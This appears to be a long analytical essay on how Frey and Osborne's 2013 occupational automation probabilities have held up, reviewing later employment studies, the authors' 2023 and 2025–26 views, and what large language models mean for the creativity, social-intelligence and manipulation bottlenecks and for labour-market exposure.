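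Brandes and Wattenhofer calculated how automatable each task is, weighting it by its share of the job, and nearly all the tasks came out close to 0 or 1. Judges have a score of 0.40, which on this reading means that about 40 per cent of a judge's work is automatable, whereas Frey and Osborne meant a 40 per cent chance that the whole job is. The individual task results are not very credible, since writing decisions on cases received a 1 while researching legal issues and writing opinions on them received a 0. Brandes and Wattenhofer offered their method as a way to refine the scores and did not recalculate the 47 per cent.

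### Employment from 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland compared the automation probabilities with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in high-risk occupations and 10.9 per cent in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The probabilities themselves were more clearly related to growth than the high-risk category was. Growth was about 6.6 percentage points lower at a probability of 1 than at 0 (p = 0.006).

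Coelli and Borland then checked whether the scores improved on the older distinction between routine and non-routine work. Employment in routine cognitive occupations, which they define as office and sales work, grew by only about 1 per cent. It grew by 11 or 12 per cent in the other three groups (routine manual, non-routine manual and non-routine cognitive). Once they allowed for these groups, the effect of the scores shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Allowing for an index of how routine each occupation's tasks are had much the same result. The effect of the scores had mostly reflected weak growth in office and sales work. About 81 per cent of routine cognitive employment was in high-risk occupations, compared with 12 per cent of non-routine cognitive employment.

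This is awkward for Frey and Osborne, who had called the existing frameworks inadequate for technology that goes beyond routine tasks. Their scores ought to have been most useful for distinguishing between non-routine occupations, but by 2018 there was little sign of that. The test isn't very precise, though, as the margin of error around the 2.7 points runs from a reduction in growth of about 8 points to an increase of about 3. Many of the technologies Frey and Osborne had in mind, such as driverless vehicles, were also not yet in wide use.

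Coelli and Borland found some support for the manipulation bottleneck, which had counted for little in the published scores. They divided employment into thirds by how much dexterity and cramped work the occupations involve. The lowest third grew about 6 points less than the middle third (p = 0.05), as one would expect if jobs with less of this work are easier to automate. But the highest third grew no faster than the middle third, and Coelli and Borland do not consider the evidence conclusive.

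Personal care aides are the most striking exception to the scores. Their probability of automation was 0.74, yet their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. The score also looks odd beside the 0.39 given to home health aides, who do similar work. The growth shows that employers wanted far more of this work done and hired people to do it, but it does not prove that machines could not do the job.

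### Later tests

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, compared the OECD's risk estimates with employment growth over about a decade in 21 countries. Those estimates derive from the 2013 labels but are not the 702 scores themselves. Employment grew by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and by 18 per cent in low-risk jobs, so the estimates were some guide to which occupations would grow slowly. Total employment still rose in every country, and the OECD's policy brief on the study adds that countries with higher automation risk in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards.

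*Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, extends the US comparison to 2024. Broady, Dunson and Barr started with 80 occupations at the two extremes of a list that ranks occupations by how useful a Microsoft chatbot is for their work. They could match 70 of these to Frey and Osborne's scores, and compared employment in 2019 and 2024.

| Risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Occupations that shrank | Average change in wages |
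|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | 21 | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | 11 | +21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | 8 | +22% |

The low-risk occupations did best, as expected from their scores, but the moderate group did worse than the high-risk group. These are simple averages that count every occupation equally, whatever its size, so a few unusual cases have a large effect. Employment of models, who have a score of 0.98, rose by 131 per cent. Without them, the high-risk average would be about −6 per cent, the same as the moderate group's. The low-risk average would fall from 8 to 5 per cent without prosthodontists, a small dental specialty that grew by 55 per cent. The proportion of occupations that shrank is less sensitive to such cases and differs little between the groups, at 58, 61 and 50 per cent.

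Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused these changes. The period includes the pandemic, and occupations from the two ends of a chatbot ranking are not a representative sample of the 702. Their paper is therefore a weaker test than Coelli and Borland's, although it covers more recent years. Still, some occupations did shrink sharply, as their high scores would suggest. Telemarketers, who share the highest score of 0.99, lost 51 per cent of their jobs, and switchboard operators (0.96) lost 47 per cent.

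### Was it a forecast?

Frey and Osborne made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But they thought high-risk jobs could be automated in "perhaps a decade or two". They called the probability axis "a rough timeline" and wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

Osborne and Frey's later statement that the study "wasn't even a prediction" is therefore only partly right. They did not forecast how many jobs would disappear, and readers who took 47 per cent as a forecast of unemployment ignored an explicit disclaimer. But they loosely forecast what machines would be able to do by some time between 2023 and 2033. The phrase "likely to be substituted" goes further, because it also concerns what employers will do.

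The individual probabilities are harder to judge because they have no date. Forecasts are usually compared with what happened by a deadline. One common measure, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened in time and 0 if it did not. With a deadline of 2033, the probability of 0.99 for telemarketers would have a Brier score of 0.0001 if the occupation had become fully automatable by then and 0.98 if it had not. Without a deadline, o can be set to 1 once an occupation becomes automatable, but it can never be set to 0, because the occupation may still become automatable later. Frey and Osborne accepted this, writing that the true answer for an occupation could be judged only once it was computerised, "at some indeterminate point in the future".

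Employment figures also measure something different from automatability. The number of people in an occupation depends on how much of its output customers want and how much labour each unit takes. If machines let each worker serve twice as many customers and the number of customers doubles, employment stays the same. Workers can also change tasks within an occupation, which counts of jobs by occupation don't show. Arntz and colleagues cite research showing that most of the adjustment to earlier computerisation happened this way.

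For the same reasons, a fall in employment does not confirm a high automation probability. Telemarketing is easy to move abroad as well as to automate, so the loss of half its US jobs in five years may have several causes.

The employment figures can be used to test the claim about timing. If most high-risk occupations had been replaced "relatively soon", their employment would have collapsed. Instead, it grew across the group between 2013 and 2018, and only seven of the 36 high-risk occupations in the Chicago paper lost more than a fifth of their jobs between 2019 and 2024. The figures also count against using the scores to predict which occupations will shrink over a few years, since Coelli and Borland predicted this equally well with a much older classification. Employment figures cannot establish whether machines are able to do the work. To find that out, someone would have to check whether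 machines can now perform each task that O\*NET lists for an occupation.

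## The three bottlenecks after large language models

Large language models now do part of the work of several occupations that looked safe in 2013. Frey and Osborne gave writers a 0.038 probability of computerisation, applications developers 0.042, mathematicians 0.047 and graphic designers 0.082. Translators, at 0.38, were in the medium-risk group.

The score for developers seems at odds with the paper's own text. Frey and Osborne wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", and that big databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs from a person's specification. That is roughly what happened. But the classifier used only nine ratings for each occupation, and none of them measured whether anyone had collected many examples of the work. Frey and Osborne treated this factor as decisive in the text, but it could affect the scores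 only through the 70 hand labels.

### The 2023 reappraisal

Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne conceded that, as a general rule, "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated". They said the same of creative work that recombines existing ideas. They expected telemarketers, call centre operators and travel agents to vanish, although they had given travel agents an automation probability of only 0.099 in 2013.

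Frey and Osborne still expected the bottlenecks to hold "in the absence of major breakthroughs". One reason was that LLMs have no bodies, while trust often depends on meeting in person. For instance, some doctors are much better than others at persuading patients to take life-saving medicines, and Frey and Osborne thought personal relationships probably help. They argued that the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate. Amazon, for example, kept human account managers for big brands such as Nestlé and used AI for smaller contracts.

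On creativity, Frey and Osborne argued that AI does best where the goal is clear, such as a high score in a video game. Nobody could have stated a goal that led to Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal presented as art, and a program trained on impressionist paintings would not have arrived at it. Frey and Osborne also thought errors would keep AI out of high-stakes settings, because nobody can reverse a fatal crash the way a student can delete an invented reference from an essay.

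Their last reason was that scaling would soon reach its limits. LLMs had already been trained on much of the internet's text, AI-written pages were likely to degrade the rest, and training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. They suggested that the upper limit of such models "may not be too far from current models".

Frey and Osborne expected LLMs to increase competition for work rather than cause widespread job losses, and compared them to satellite navigation. Once drivers no longer needed to memorise streets, Uber could recruit almost anyone with a car, and drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent in the cities it entered. They expected LLMs to help less skilled writers and designers undercut better ones in the same way. Early experiments were consistent with this. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer service agents by 14 per cent, with the largest gains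 among novices. People have limited time for reading and watching, so Frey and Osborne doubted that demand for content would grow enough to protect incumbents' pay.

This forecast is hard to fault because it applies only if there are no breakthroughs. If the advances since 2023 count as breakthroughs, the forecast no longer applies. Otherwise, parts of it were wrong. Either way, it is not a good guide to what machines can do now.

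### The authors' later views

In September 2025, Frey revisited the bottlenecks on SuperDataScience's podcast *AI, Automation and the Future of Work*. He called the progress in chatbots tremendous and said the latest models were probably better tutors than he was. But he expected AI to make in-person communication more valuable, because AI-written letters and reports tend to resemble each other. He also doubted that an LLM trained on everything written before 1900 could have produced the Wright brothers' design, since its data on flight would have consisted largely of failed attempts.

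In a World Economic Forum interview at Davos in early 2026, Frey said the era of scaling was ending and that AI needed new ideas. He also extended the argument about competition to offshoring. An accountant in New York earns about ten times as much as one in Manila, so if AI narrows the gap in their productivity, firms may move the work abroad, which would affect the New York accountant much as automation would.

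Osborne's most recent published remarks appear in the University of Oxford profile *Meeting the needs of society with AI*. The university updated the page in 2026, but the remarks seem to date from about 2023. In them, Osborne worried less about mass unemployment than about workers losing income. Osborne considered human intelligence and creativity the hardest things to replace, but admitted that it was difficult to say what machines would be unable to do within ten years.

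### Creative intelligence: mathematical proofs

Mathematics is a good test of the creative bottleneck because the 2013 paper used mathematicians as an example of workers whom this bottleneck protects. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI model's results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

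One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her as saying that much of the AI's proof was unclear to her, but that it contains a completely new construction. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November.

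These results are hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs only recombine existing ideas or converge on a consensus. Another November result contradicted what many experts believed about the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2.

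The 2023 claim that LLMs "compete with average human talent rather than with superstars" is also much less convincing now. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result because they had heard rumours of the AI proof.

Frey and Osborne could still reply that a proof has an unusually clear standard of success, which software can often check. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. People had also chosen the problems, so the proofs are evidence of great inventiveness in reaching a goal, but weaker evidence of an ability to choose one.

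Mathematics also differs from the arts, where no checker can settle whether a work is good. But few writers or designers are paid for radical originality like Duchamp's. Most write copy, adapt a style or produce variations for a client, which is the kind of recombination that Frey and Osborne conceded to AI in 2023. Even if they are right about radical originality, it protects only a small part of the occupations they gave an automation probability below 0.1.

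### Social intelligence: persuasion and care

Persuasion was one of the nine variables behind the 2013 scores, and software can now do some of the work it involves. Frey and Osborne noted in their reappraisal that chatbots can analyse the language of estate agents and insurance brokers and pick out the phrases most likely to persuade customers. Negotiation was another of the variables, and by 2023 Walmart was using AI to negotiate prices with some of its vendors.

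"Assisting and caring for others" remains a stronger barrier to automation. O\*NET's definition includes medical attention and personal assistance as well as emotional support. A chatbot can offer comforting words, but it cannot lift a patient out of bed. That part of care is hard to automate because the work is physical, so it belongs with perception and manipulation more than with social intelligence.

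Frey's argument about in-person trust concerns what customers and patients prefer, which better engineering may not change. Preferences do change, though. Frey said on the podcast that unions once argued people would not feel safe in a lift without an operator, but passengers got used to it. He expected the same to happen with driverless cars. People may value a human nurse or teacher for longer than they valued a lift operator, but the 2013 variables do not measure that preference.

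### Perception and manipulation: cars and robots

In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected the perception and manipulation bottleneck to ease first. For much of the work done on a screen, the creative and social intelligence bottlenecks have eased before it. This order fits better with the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation, which Frey and Osborne quoted in 2023, that it is easier to give a computer adult performance on intelligence tests than a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

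Frey and Osborne acknowledged in 2023 that computer vision had improved. They worried more about events too rare to appear in the training data, and asked how a driverless car would respond to a snowman in the road. Developers can add simulated scenes to the data, but these leave out whatever the developers failed to anticipate.

Automated driving has advanced further than the reappraisal suggested. Frey and Osborne expected near-term automation to stay mostly in structured places such as warehouses, harbours and mines. But by September 2025 Jon Krohn, who hosted Frey on the podcast, was regularly taking driverless Waymo taxis through San Francisco, where traffic is unstructured and high-stakes, and said he preferred them to Uber. Frey replied that transport was "still just very much at the beginning" of its transformation, and that progress in robotics was noticeable but slower than in AI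 generally. The bottleneck therefore looks weaker for driving than for plumbing or cleaning, where a robot has to handle unfamiliar objects as well as avoid them.

### Where the 2013 argument failed

In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that people would have to spell out their creative values and common sense before a machine could use either. LLMs don't need this because they learn from examples.

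During the first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this over a large part of the internet teaches the model a great deal about how jokes, arguments and conversations go, although nobody has written down the rules.

Human ratings can then stand in for a statement of values. In a common method, people compare two answers, a and b, and a second model learns a score r for each:

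P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The formula that predicts which answer people will prefer is the same logistic function that Frey and Osborne used for occupations. If answer a scores 0.85 more than answer b, the formula predicts that people will prefer a about 70 per cent of the time. Developers then train the LLM to produce answers with higher scores. The raters need to recognise a better joke but don't have to explain why it is better.

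Frey and Osborne had relied on the same idea when they trained a classifier on hand labels instead of writing a formula for automatability. In their reappraisal, they wrote that making a subtle joke had only ever required a large database of jokes and a way to benchmark the results, and that "We now have both". This makes their argument sound more prescient than it was, since in 2013 they had called stating values the main obstacle.

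Part of the argument still holds, because ratings record what raters already like and so are a poor guide to work that would change people's taste. People also still disagree about value, but a firm can sell a design without resolving that disagreement.

### From doing a task to replacing a worker

In October 2023, Frey and Osborne wrote in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* that generative AI was "not yet an automation technology", because a person had to prompt it and then select, check and edit the output. Agents that carry out long tasks by themselves have reduced the need for prompting. People still have to check the output, and Frey has since made this the centre of his argument.

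In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), Frey calls the time people spend checking AI's work a "verification tax". The net gain is the time AI saves in producing a draft minus this tax. If AI saves a lawyer four hours on a motion and checking the citations takes three, the firm gains one hour. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in 2026 with fabricated citations, which opposing counsel caught. Frey also cites a trial in which AI tools made experienced software developers about 19 per cent slower. That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

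The verification tax depends on a test Frey and Osborne used in 2013, whether someone can readily check success. They used it to decide whether a machine could do a task at all. LLMs now do many tasks whose results are hard to check, and the difficulty of checking affects how many people a firm still needs. That difficulty is a more plausible obstacle to automation than a lack of creativity, though it will shrink if AI makes fewer mistakes or becomes good at finding them.

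Counting tasks can also make a job look safer than it is. Frey points out that the electric washing machine automated the work of laundresses without a robot that carried clothes to a well, washed them by hand and hung them out. He also imagines a school bus that drives itself but still needs an adult to look after the children. The job survives in some form, but the employer may no longer want someone with a driver's skills.

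### Which workers are exposed

In Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates, the probability of computerisation fell steeply as wages and education rose. They concluded that computers would mainly replace low-skill, low-wage workers in the near future. Measures designed for LLMs show a different pattern. They estimate exposure, which is the extent to which LLMs could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone loses a job.

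*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counted a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It estimated that about 80 per cent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent had at least half. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025) examined actual use by matching 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot to work activities in O\*NET. Interpreters and translators ranked highest.

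| Measure | What it counts | Evidence | Relation to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Occupations whose tasks computers could all do | 70 hand labels and a classifier | Risk falls steeply as wages rise |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Tasks that an LLM could speed up by half | Ratings by people and by GPT-4 | Exposure tends to rise with wages |
| Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025 | Work activities that Copilot helps with or performs | Records of use | Only a weak relation |

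The measures do not directly contradict each other, because speeding up half of a lawyer's tasks is much less than automating the whole job. But anyone who used the 2013 scores to predict which workers AI would affect first would have wrongly focused mainly on low-paid workers instead of higher-paid ones.

### Employment in exposed occupations

Translators are the best-studied case. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. The result held when they used an instrumental variable, a source of variation in app use that should not itself depend on the demand for translators. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of US employment has fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak, and that their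 number has fallen markedly over the last five years. However, translation is unusually well suited to automation because the machine's output is close to the whole product.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied a wider range of occupations in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They compared workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

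This seems to conflict with the 2023 reappraisal, which predicted that novices would gain the most. Both findings could be true, since AI can make each novice more productive while letting a firm hire fewer of them. The payroll study also found that employment adjusted much more than pay, whereas Frey and Osborne had emphasised pay. But the study's controls cannot rule out every other cause. If firms cut junior technology jobs after 2022 because borrowing had become expensive or because they had overhired earlier, some of those cuts would look like an effect of AI.

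The main dissent comes from economists who look at the labour market as a whole. Yale University's Budget Lab concluded in October 2025 that the labour market "has not experienced a discernible disruption" in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Branded a 'Corporate Fiction' by Oxford Economics*. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also saw no significant impact on the US labour market in July 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026).

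The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2 per cent of all employment, a 13 per cent fall in their employment would lower the total by only about a quarter of one per cent, which is easy to miss in national figures.

Later evidence on pay fits Frey and Osborne's 2023 prediction better than the payroll study does. Hale (2026), in *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage*, reported in September on research suggesting that AI may be slowing US wage growth without necessarily taking jobs. This evidence is early, however, and slower wage growth alone would not show that novices had undercut more skilled competitors.
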